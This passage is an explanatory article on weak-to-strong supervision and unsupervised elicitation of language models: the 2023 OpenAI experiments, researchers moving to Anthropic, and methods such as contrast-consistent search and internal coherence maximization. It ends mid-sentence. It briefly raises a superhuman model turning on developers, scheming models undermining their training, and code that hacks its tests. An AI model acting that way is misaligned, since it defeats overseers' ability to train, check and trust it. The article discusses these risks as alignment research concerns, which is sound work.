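# Weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation at Anthropic since 2024

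## Weak-to-strong generalization and the researchers who took it to Anthropic

Weak-to-strong generalization is an effect in machine learning in which a model trained on the judgements of a less capable supervisor outperforms that supervisor. Researchers at OpenAI named and measured it in December 2023. They were studying a small-scale version of a problem they expected to face later, when people would have to train AI systems that outperform them. Some of those researchers have since worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One line of work there trains a model on labels that the model produces itself. Another uses AI agents to look for better ways of training a strong model with a weak supervisor.

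A language model begins as a *pretrained model*, or *base model*, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, but has not been trained towards any desired behaviour. A base model can hold a lot of knowledge and still answer a question badly, because a plausible continuation of a question may be a wrong answer or another question. Developers therefore *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Each example comes with a *label*, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "true" or "false" for a claim. *Golden labels* are labels that researchers treat as correct and use to measure the best a method could achieve.

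Nobody can write out the right answer in advance for open-ended work such as conversation, so the usual approach is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People pick the better of two replies, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during training, in place of the human judges.

All of this depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. If developers train such a model on human verdicts anyway, it might learn the intended task, or it might learn to reproduce the verdicts, mistakes included, and answer as a person would even when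 it could do better.

### The 2023 experiment

Nobody had a superhuman model to test this on, so OpenAI's superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman student. This seemed promising because a pretrained model should already have most of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal representation of whether the code follows the instructions, so the supervisor only has to indicate which task is wanted rather than teach it.

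The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the compute used to pretrain them spanned seven orders of magnitude. For the language tasks, the researchers split a dataset in half and fine-tuned a small model, the *weak supervisor*, on golden labels for one half. The weak supervisor then labelled the other half, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model, the *strong student*, on those labels alone. Separately, they fine-tuned a large model on golden labels and used its score, the *ceiling*, as a proxy for the large model's full ability on the task.

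To compare tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 80%, the student has closed 20 of the 30 points, so PGR is 0.67. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap: closing 2 points of a 4-point gap gives 0.5, as does closing 20 points of a 40-point gap.

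The researchers consulted golden labels many times while developing their methods, which people supervising a superhuman model could not do. To limit this problem, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The language tasks were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, converted to yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels worked well. Even across the widest gaps in compute, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is encouraging if students keep growing.

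On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues also tried putting five worked examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. For the largest models, this did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks. The knowledge was evidently easy to elicit, even for a weak supervisor, which is a reason to discount these results somewhat.

Results were more mixed on chess puzzles from lichess.org, where the models had to produce the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some students did worse than a model of the same size with no fine-tuning, since the pretraining data already contained many games by good players.

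*Bootstrapping* through a chain of increasingly large models helped in chess. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the full-sized student. Three small steps worked better than one large step, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

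Results were worst for reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of two replies a human rater had preferred, on data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without the human preferences, before training it on the weak labels. It reached 30 to 40% when they also stopped training at the point where golden labels showed the student performing best, but this is a form of cheating, because real supervisors would have no golden labels.

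The poor result on reward modelling matters more for the argument about RLHF than the good results do, because RLHF relies on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work. They left open why reward modelling is so much harder than the language datasets.

### The confidence loss

A student that trains long enough on a supervisor's labels will pick up the supervisor's errors. In the 2023 experiments, when the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then began to drop before the student had finished one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at peak true accuracy would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR.

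The team's main remedy was to let the student overrule its supervisor. They changed the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small, to a mixture of two penalties:

L = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, h)

Each symbol stands for something simple.

- *s* is the student's current probability that the answer is "yes".
- *w* is the supervisor's probability for the same question, the weak label.
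- *h* is the student's own prediction after rounding: 1 if *s* is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target, here *w* or *h*.
- α is a weight between 0 and 1. It moves the training away from the supervisor's labels and towards the student's own predictions.

The two penalties can be merged into one, with a single blended target:

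L = CE(s, (1 − α) · w + α · h)

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold, so *h* is 1. With α at 0, the target is 0.3, and training moves the student toward the supervisor's answer. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but keeps its answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in "yes" even though the supervisor favored "no".

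Burns and colleagues used a maximum α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They raised it gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels dominated early on. They also reset the threshold for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions rounded to "yes". Without a rule like this, a student could reduce the second penalty to zero by answering "yes" to everything with full confidence. The rule assumes that the researchers know roughly how many answers should be "yes", and it is practical only for tasks with a handful of possible answers, which rules out most of what people use language models for.

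With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as intended. For small students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, which makes sense because it reinforces the student's existing predictions, right or wrong, and a small student's predictions are not much better than its supervisor's.

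In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, OpenAI reported that a GPT-4 model trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor and an auxiliary confidence loss performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It acknowledged that the method still failed on ChatGPT's preference data. OpenAI also released code for the experiments and offered $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman models.

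### Where the analogy breaks

Burns and colleagues named two ways their set-up differs from the real problem, and both probably make their results look too good.

They called one *imitation saliency*. A future model trained on most of what people have written will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so "answer as the human labeller would" will be an easy pattern to find in its training labels, perhaps easier than "answer correctly". Large language models get no comparable training in predicting small ones. In the experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, which helps weak-to-strong training but may not carry over to human supervisors.

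The team tested an extreme case by adding a line to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer, so that copying it took no skill. Weak-to-strong generalization nearly vanished. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, against roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. Other experiments held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. Random errors did little harm, because a student cannot learn to predict noise and averages it out given enough data. Students were much faster to learn systematic errors that are easy to spot, such as getting all the longest questions wrong. A supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from it, and human mistakes tend to be systematic.

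The other difference is *pretraining leakage*. The text that GPT-4 learned from contains good human answers to questions much like the test questions, so a strong model could already have seen examples of the performance that researchers were trying to bring out of it. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from, so any superhuman ability it has may be *latent*, meaning that the model has the ability but doesn't show it when simply asked.

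A small vision experiment in the same paper bears on this. The students were image models that had learned without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, a much older image classifier, which scored 56.6%. One student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. Another reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. So weak labels can bring out an ability that a model never saw demonstrated. But people can classify photographs well, so the experiment cannot show whether the same holds for tasks beyond human ability.

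The paper also examined what happens when the supervisor is reliable but can only handle easy cases. In *easy-to-hard generalization*, a model trains on correctly labelled easy examples in the hope that it will also do better on hard ones. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on average across the whole test set, and on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

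### Scalable oversight, the other half of the plan

In fine-tuning on weak labels, the supervisor stays the same and the goal is to improve what the student learns from its labels. *Scalable oversight* is meant to improve the supervisor instead, by helping people judge work that is too hard for them to judge unaided. For example, one model can criticise another's answer, or a task can be split into pieces small enough for a person to check.

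In a blog post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike sketched eight ways to use the two together. He thought either one would be enough if it worked perfectly, but he expected to use both. In one scheme, people compare answers with the help of an AI assistant, and their comparisons are used to train the most powerful available model as a reward model with the best weak-to-strong technique. In another, the model is trained with scalable oversight, and a reward model trained from human labels by weak-to-strong methods serves only as an independent check. Most of the schemes need a reward model that stays accurate while another model optimizes hard against it, which Leike said his team had not yet studied.

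Leike also worried that using the method on tasks nobody can check would require a "leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model could probably tell when developers were taking that leap, and that would be the obvious time for it to turn on them. He wrote that he preferred instead to use weak-to-strong training as one of many consistency checks on a model's claims, alongside the laws of logic and probability and asking the same question in different ways. A model that passed enough of these checks would have to be either truthful or an extraordinarily consistent liar.

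Consistency also appears in the 2023 paper, in a list of properties that correct answers should have and that researchers could measure without golden labels. Correct answers should be consistent with one another. They should also be *salient* to the model, meaning that the model readily picks out the concept behind them when it looks for a pattern in examples. Anthropic's later work builds on both properties.

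In a LessWrong post, Ansh argued that researchers should treat scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as a single research direction and test each against the other. A practical obstacle at the time was that scalable oversight needs a weak model that can at least follow instructions. A GPT-2-level supervisor cannot, but weak-to-strong experiments are most informative when the gap between the weak and strong models is that wide. Ansh was also unsure how to become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on a model that is *scheming* (deliberately undermining its own training or evaluation), although he did not think this problem was fatal.

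The work was part of a larger plan that Burns and colleagues adopted from Leike and Sutskever. Developers would first build a model capable enough to do alignment research, align it with every available method, and check it with tests such as deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They would then give it a large amount of compute to work on aligning vastly superhuman systems, rather than try to align those systems directly themselves. Weak-to-strong training is one of the methods for aligning the first model. In what he called a rough educated guess, Leike put the target of weak-to-strong training at less than four orders of magnitude of pretraining compute beyond human level, and superintelligence at more than ten.

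The paper listed the assumptions the plan needs. One is that pretrained models, however capable, will not have long-term goals, and so will not be deceiving anyone before fine-tuning starts. Another is that the concept developers want, such as honesty, comes naturally enough to the model for weak labels to pick it out. A third is that somewhat superhuman models will be around long enough to finish the research before much stronger ones arrive.

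### The move to Anthropic

The superalignment team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. On leaving, Leike said that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). On 28 May (the date given in Mobile World Live's *Former OpenAI safety co-lead joins rival Anthropic*), he announced that he had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", all of which were part of the plan he had helped write at OpenAI.

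According to Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead*, Leike would report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and the company's existing scalable oversight researchers would eventually report to Leike. By March 2025, Leike described himself on his own page as co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team and gave his team's aim as researching how to align an automated alignment researcher.

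Collin Burns, the first author of the 2023 paper, followed. His LinkedIn profile lists December 2024 as his start date at Anthropic, as Hansen noted in *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Leike credits Burns with proposing the weak-to-strong approach. Burns had earlier co-written *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which set out a way to find truth-like features inside a model without labels, so his interest in doing without a supervisor predates the weak-to-strong work.

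Burns has since left Anthropic. In spring 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates the most advanced AI models, and then gave the post to Chris Fall. Accounts of the reversal differ. Hansen cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who say the department picked Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

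Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another of the 2023 authors, also appears on Anthropic's later papers. But Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the main later papers, and many of the co-authors had not been on the OpenAI team. Research fellows did much of the work. Anthropic introduced its Fellows Program, a pilot to speed up safety research and develop new researchers, on its *Alignment Science Blog* in December 2024. The following June, it published a new algorithm there for eliciting skills from pretrained models without a weak supervisor.

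## Unsupervised elicitation and how it differs from weak supervision

Anthropic's algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels it produced itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that this can work because pretrained models already have rich representations of concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so developers should not need to teach them much. The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments relied on the same assumption, but a weak supervisor gives the student some outside information, while a model that labels its own training data must already have nearly everything it needs.

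### Eliciting and teaching

*Eliciting* a capability means bringing out something a model already represents but doesn't show when simply asked, while *teaching* adds something the model did not have. Test scores alone cannot separate the two. Suppose two base models both score 50% on true-or-false chemistry questions, one because it treats each question as text to continue, even though it represents the relevant chemistry, and the other because it doesn't represent that chemistry at all. Fine-tuning might bring both to 90%, but it would have to supply more information to the second model.

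Donoway, Joren, Leike and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* by restricting how much of a model the training could change. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of a language model's billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The researchers trained only a few parameters, chosen at random, and worked out how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed.

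Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve across task formats, model sizes and model families, and for reasoning models.

At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That is very little room for a new skill, so most of the improvement must come from what the model learned in pretraining. The 50% is a best case, though, and the parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same result with fewer.

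Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reached a similar result with a different method. They asked how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task, given access to a model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, all of which count towards its length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, their pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. High scores depended on pretraining. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, the best score they could reach with any program was 1.1% when the weights were random and 67.6% after pretraining.

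Getting the last part of the improvement out of a pretrained model can take a far longer program. The maths score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers post-trained the model, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, though this may be partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training examples. A skill can evidently be partly latent, so that a short prompt brings out much of it but the rest needs a lot of training.

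### Counting the bits

The number of trained parameters is a crude measure, because a parameter may end up storing almost nothing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed counting the information itself. Imagine sending the training labels one at a time to someone who has the same model and the same questions. A label the model expects takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. After each label, both copies of the model train on it, so later labels become cheaper. *Excess description length* (EDL) is the total cost, minus what the same number of new labels would cost once training is over:

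EDL = (bits to send the *n* training labels) − *n* × (bits per new label for the trained model)

If sending 100 labels during training takes 60 bits, and the trained model needs 0.2 bits for each new label, EDL is 60 − (100 × 0.2) = 40 bits. This is the information the model learned from the labels and can use on new questions. Random labels give an EDL of about zero however long training lasts, because memorising them doesn't help predict new ones.

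When training elicits a skill, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, because the first few examples provide most of the information about which of its skills the model should use. For example, a model could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer is wanted. EDL per example can rise at first when training teaches a skill, because the model has to see many of the skill's parts before it can handle new questions.

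Methods that train only a small set of parameters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and at 1 bit or more for teaching. The best evidence that these thresholds track the distinction comes from an experiment in which the researchers first taught a model a related skill (multiplication, in one case). A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the same measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and reports that a single example is sometimes enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

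A similar pattern holds for single facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to match medical terms with their identifiers in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of disease traits. The strongest predictor of how fast the model learned a pair was whether it already contained the information but did not reliably give it as its first answer.

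EDL depends on the training algorithm, has so far been worked out only for fine-tuning on labelled examples, and cannot distinguish understanding from pattern matching. A more important limit for ICM is that these experiments used correct labels. They show that a model may need very little information to perform a task, which makes it plausible that a short description could supply enough. They don't show that a weak supervisor or the model itself can supply it.

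In the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take as input a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on golden labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels. When the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, a probe then trained on golden labels reached 78%. So the weak labels, despite their mistakes, had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations.

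### Looking for truth without labels

Burns had tried to do without labels a year earlier, while at UC Berkeley. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worried in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people or to please them would learn to repeat their errors. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trains a linear probe on the model's activations and ignores its outputs.

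CCS starts by turning each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations for each. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training makes the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

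consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should, since exactly one of the two statements is true. A probe could also make this term zero by uselessly assigning 0.5 to every statement. The confidence term rules this out by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities, which pushes it towards 0. The confidence term isn't enough on its own either, because calling every statement false would minimise it.

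If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the question "Are cats mammals?", the consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The total would be 0.25 if the probe assigned 0.5 to both answers, and 1 if it assigned 0 to both.

A CCS probe that gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No" gets no penalty, and neither does one that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". So although CCS can sort statements into two groups, it doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues suggested a way to determine this without labels in principle, but in their tests they used whichever assignment scored higher, which requires labels.

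CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, excluding a sixth model that had been trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment so that half of the answers came out each way, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The advantage over direct questioning was therefore small, and CCS did worse for one of the five models.

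A test closer to the original worry used prompts with wrongly answered questions before each new one, to lead the models into further mistakes. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly. CCS on the same model stayed at about 83%. This is only one model, but it shows a case where the activations held a better answer than the one the model gave.

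Neither penalty measures truth, so CCS works only if truth is the most prominent feature left after the averages are subtracted. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) questions that assumption. ICM also requires that the model be able to infer each label from the others. In a direct comparison by Wen and colleagues, ICM did much better than CCS, scoring 77% against 67% at judging solutions to GSM8K problems, 91% against 63% at judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and 68% against 53% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They gave CCS an advantage by choosing the best layer of the model and the better of the two readings for each task.

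### Whether it is a special case of weak-to-strong generalization

Wen and colleagues suggest that unsupervised elicitation is a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which they "ignore the weak human supervision altogether". They do not develop the idea, but it can be tested using the confidence loss from 2023, which trains the student towards the target (1 − α) · w + α · h, where *w* is the supervisor's label and *h* is the student's own rounded prediction. At α = 1, *w* drops out and the student trains only on its own answers. People still supply one thing, the rule that half of the answers must be "yes", which stops the model from giving every example the same label, much as ICM's consistency rules do. The largest students in 2023 trained with α at up to 0.75, so their own answers already made up as much as three quarters of the target.

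The method would probably fail at α = 1, however. In the 2023 set-up, the researchers replaced each model's output layer with a two-way classifier and set its starting weights to those for the tokens "0" and "1". The student's first answers therefore had little to do with the task, and training on them would only have made the student more confident in them. The supervisor's labels mattered most at the start, when α was close to zero, because the student learned from them what the task was and which answer counted as "yes". ICM gets this information from the wording of the task instead.

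Success is also hard to measure, because without a supervisor there is no performance gap to recover. One could replace the supervisor's score with the model's score when asked directly. By that measure CCS recovered (71.2 − 67.2) / (83.7 − 67.2), or about 0.24. But this measures how much a method improves on asking the model directly, whereas the 2023 question was how far a student can surpass the people supervising it.

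*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. This guarantee doesn't apply to unsupervised elicitation, which has no teacher. The paper also attributes the main limits on the student to the weak model and the training objective, so removing the weak model leaves the objective as the main limit.

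Unsupervised elicitation and weak supervision are better described as related but distinct approaches. Easy-to-hard generalization is also related to them, as is ordinary *self-training*, in which a model learns from some correct labels, then labels more data and trains on the result.

| Method | Who supplies the labels | What people contribute | What counts as success | What must be true of the strong model |
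|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A less capable supervisor | Imperfect judgements on individual examples | Beating the supervisor and approaching the ceiling | It represents the task and learns it more readily than the supervisor's errors |
| Easy-to-hard generalization | A reliable source, for easy examples only | Correct answers to easy examples | Doing better on hard examples | The skill it uses on easy examples also works on hard ones |
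| Unsupervised elicitation | The strong model | A task description and consistency rules | Matching a model trained on golden labels | It represents the task and picks it out from the description |
| Ordinary self-training | The model, after a start on correct labels | A small labelled set | Beating a model trained on the small set alone | Its early predictions are mostly right |

ICM can also go wrong in a different way from weak supervision. A weak supervisor labels thousands of examples separately, and the student can average out its mistakes if they are random. In ICM, people write a sentence such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" and a rule that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. If the model interprets "helpful" differently than its developers intended, the error affects every label in the same direction. Students in the 2023 experiments quickly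 learned this kind of systematic error.

Wen and colleagues accept that aligning a model this way would still require people to write the principles it should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended, for example with scalable oversight. If the model is more capable than the people checking it, they are weak supervisors in the 2023 sense and face the same difficulty in judging its work.

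## How internal coherence maximization chooses labels

ICM searches for a set of labels that gets a high score, where the score depends only on the pretrained model and a few rules of logic. It uses this score because it has to find good labels without comparing any of them with the right answers.

Wen and colleagues first turn each task into statements that are either true or false. On the maths task, a statement contains a question and a proposed solution, followed by the words "I think this Claim is". On the comparison task, it contains a user's request and two replies, with the claim that Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B. A second statement contains the same replies but claims that B is better than A. A statement's label is "True" or "False", depending on which the model assigns a higher probability as the next word.

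### The score

Call the set of labelled statements D, and let *xᵢ* be one of its statements and *yᵢ* the label it currently has. The score of the whole set is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = the sum, over every statement in D, of log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled statements)

I(D) = the number of contradictions among the labels

P(D) measures *mutual predictability*, which is how well the model can infer each label from all the others. For each statement, the prompt contains all the other statements with their labels, and the model assigns a probability to the label of the one left out. P(D) is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities. A label with probability 1 adds 0 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds about −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds about −4.6. P(D) is therefore never above zero, and it is close to zero when the model can easily predict every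 label from the rest.

The calculation relies on *in-context learning*, the ability of a pretrained model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. If the labels all follow one concept the model learned in pretraining, such as whether the sums are right, the model can infer it from the examples and give the missing label a high probability. Random labels have no pattern to find, so the probabilities stay near one half. This term therefore penalises labels that do not fit together.

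Under mutual predictability alone, labelling everything the same way can score better than labelling everything correctly. If a prompt contains 100 statements all labelled "True", the model is almost certain to predict "True" for the next one, whatever it is about. The *logical consistency* term, I(D), is meant to prevent this by penalizing labels that cannot all be right, such as marking two opposite comparisons as true, or two solutions to the same maths problem that end in different answers.

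The paper defines *c* as a function that checks whether two labels are consistent, but the formula sums *c* to count inconsistencies, so *c* has to equal 1 when two labels conflict. The sum runs over every ordered pair of statements, so it counts each conflicting pair twice.

The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues always started with α = 50, which makes the penalty for a contradiction small.

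### Four statements, three labellings

The paper illustrates the score with four statements that set honesty against lying and correct code against code that hacks its tests (code written to make the tests pass without doing the job). In paraphrase, they are:

1. An honest answer is better than a lie.
2. A lie is better than an honest answer.
3. Correct code is better than code that hacks its tests.
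4. Code that hacks its tests is better than correct code.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and α is 50.

| Labelling | Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Mixed | True, False, False, True | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| Everything true | True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

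For the sensible labelling, the sum is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42, and multiplying by 50 gives −21.1. The mixed labelling marks honesty as better in conversation and cheating as better in code. It is logically consistent, but no familiar idea connects its labels, so the model predicts them poorly, and this low mutual predictability makes the score much lower.

Labelling everything true breaks the rules twice, once in each pair, and each violation is counted twice, so the penalty is 4. It still scores higher than the sensible labelling, −14.3 against −21.1, because the gain in predictability outweighs the penalty. With these probabilities, the sensible labelling scores higher only if α is below about 18.5. Wen and colleagues lowered α to 30 or 20 when the search was too slow, but no further.

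The same example has a fourth interesting labelling, the sensible one with every label flipped, which contains no contradictions. After reading three flipped labels, a model may well predict that the fourth is flipped too, so mutual predictability would hardly count against this labelling. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse *coherence*, a close relative of the ICM score that shows the weakness more clearly. The model predicts the first label with no other labels in view, the second given the first, and so on, and coherence is the sum of the log probabilities it gives these labels. If the order makes no difference, this sum is the log probability of the whole labelling. With the sign changed, it is the length of the message needed to send all the labels, much like the first term of excess description length.

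Suppose a model is labelling four examples. It gives a probability of 0.99 to the sensible labelling, 0.01 to the one with every label flipped, and 0 to any other. Coherence, the natural log of a labelling's probability, is −0.01 for the sensible labelling and −4.6 for the flipped one. Mutual predictability is 0 for both, because it scores each label given all the others, and any three labels determine the fourth. It therefore doesn't penalize the flipped labelling for being unlikely overall.

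ICM probably avoids flipped labels because of how its search starts. The first few labels are random, so they favour neither the correct labels nor the flipped ones, and the model's ordinary understanding of the words "true" and "better" can determine which the later labels follow. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Wen and colleagues began the search with labels that were all wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately.

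### Repairing contradictions

Wen and colleagues found that maximising U(D) alone still left many contradictions, so ICM also removes them directly with a routine called ConsistencyFix. The routine picks a pair of examples whose labels conflict, computes U(D) for every combination of labels the rules permit for that pair, and chooses the combination with the highest value. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times.

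ICM makes these repairs before it decides whether to keep a new label. Suppose the set already contains several solutions to one maths problem, all with the same wrong answer and all labelled "True", and the model then labels a new solution with the right answer "True" as well. If ICM scored the set at this point, the new label would add several contradictions at once and the search would probably reject it. Because repair comes first, ICM reconsiders the old labels along with the new one.

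In the paper's prose, ConsistencyFix selects the best consistent combination, but in its pseudo-code, it makes the change only if the result also scores higher than the contradictory labels it would replace. With that condition, it could not fix the "everything true" labelling above. Changing one pair would leave the other pair in conflict, with a penalty of 2, and the four labels would then need an average probability of about 0.94 to beat −14.3. When most labels already follow a sensible idea, the condition does little harm, since the consistent combination is usually more predictable too. Repair therefore has to begin before a bad pattern is established, and ICM does run ConsistencyFix on the starting labels before the search begins.

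The rules differ by task. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues describe them for four of the datasets that Wen and colleagues used.

- **Comparisons.** One of the two opposite statements must be true and the other false. This is slightly stricter than the rule in the ICM paper, which says only that they cannot both be true. Under the looser rule, labelling every statement "False" would contradict nothing.
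- **Maths problems.** Solutions with different final answers cannot both be true, and solutions with the same final answer must get the same label. All of them may be false. The part about equal answers is a simplification, because Wen and colleagues' golden labels also take the intermediate steps into account, and a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning.
- **TruthfulQA.** Answers to the same question must get the same label if their golden labels match, and opposite labels if they do not.

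The last rule, for TruthfulQA, is a problem for a method that is supposed to use no labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues' short summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, describes it as a ban on marking two different answers to one question as correct, which would need no golden labels. But Shrivastava and colleagues report that the rule as applied groups answers by their golden labels. In their example, the question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same golden label, so the rule forces the model to call them all true or all false. A model that is sure about Rome then gets Saint Petersburg right without having to judge it separately. The model is never told which group is the true one, but the grouping reduces each question to a single choice between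 two options.

### The search

A set of 2,560 statements, the size of the TruthfulQA and maths training sets, has 2 to the power of 2,560 possible labellings, too many for any computer to score. ICM instead searches with a method inspired by *simulated annealing*, which improves a solution through small changes but sometimes accepts a change that makes it worse, more often early in the search than later. Accepting these changes lets the search leave a labelling that no single change can improve but that is far from the best.

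It starts with eight statements chosen at random and labelled at random. Eight is a compromise. With no examples, the model does not have enough context to understand the task and its labels are close to guesses. When Wen and colleagues instead began with labels for the entire dataset, either random ones or the model's own unaided answers, the search often got stuck near that poor start. After repairing any contradictions among the eight, ICM repeats these steps:

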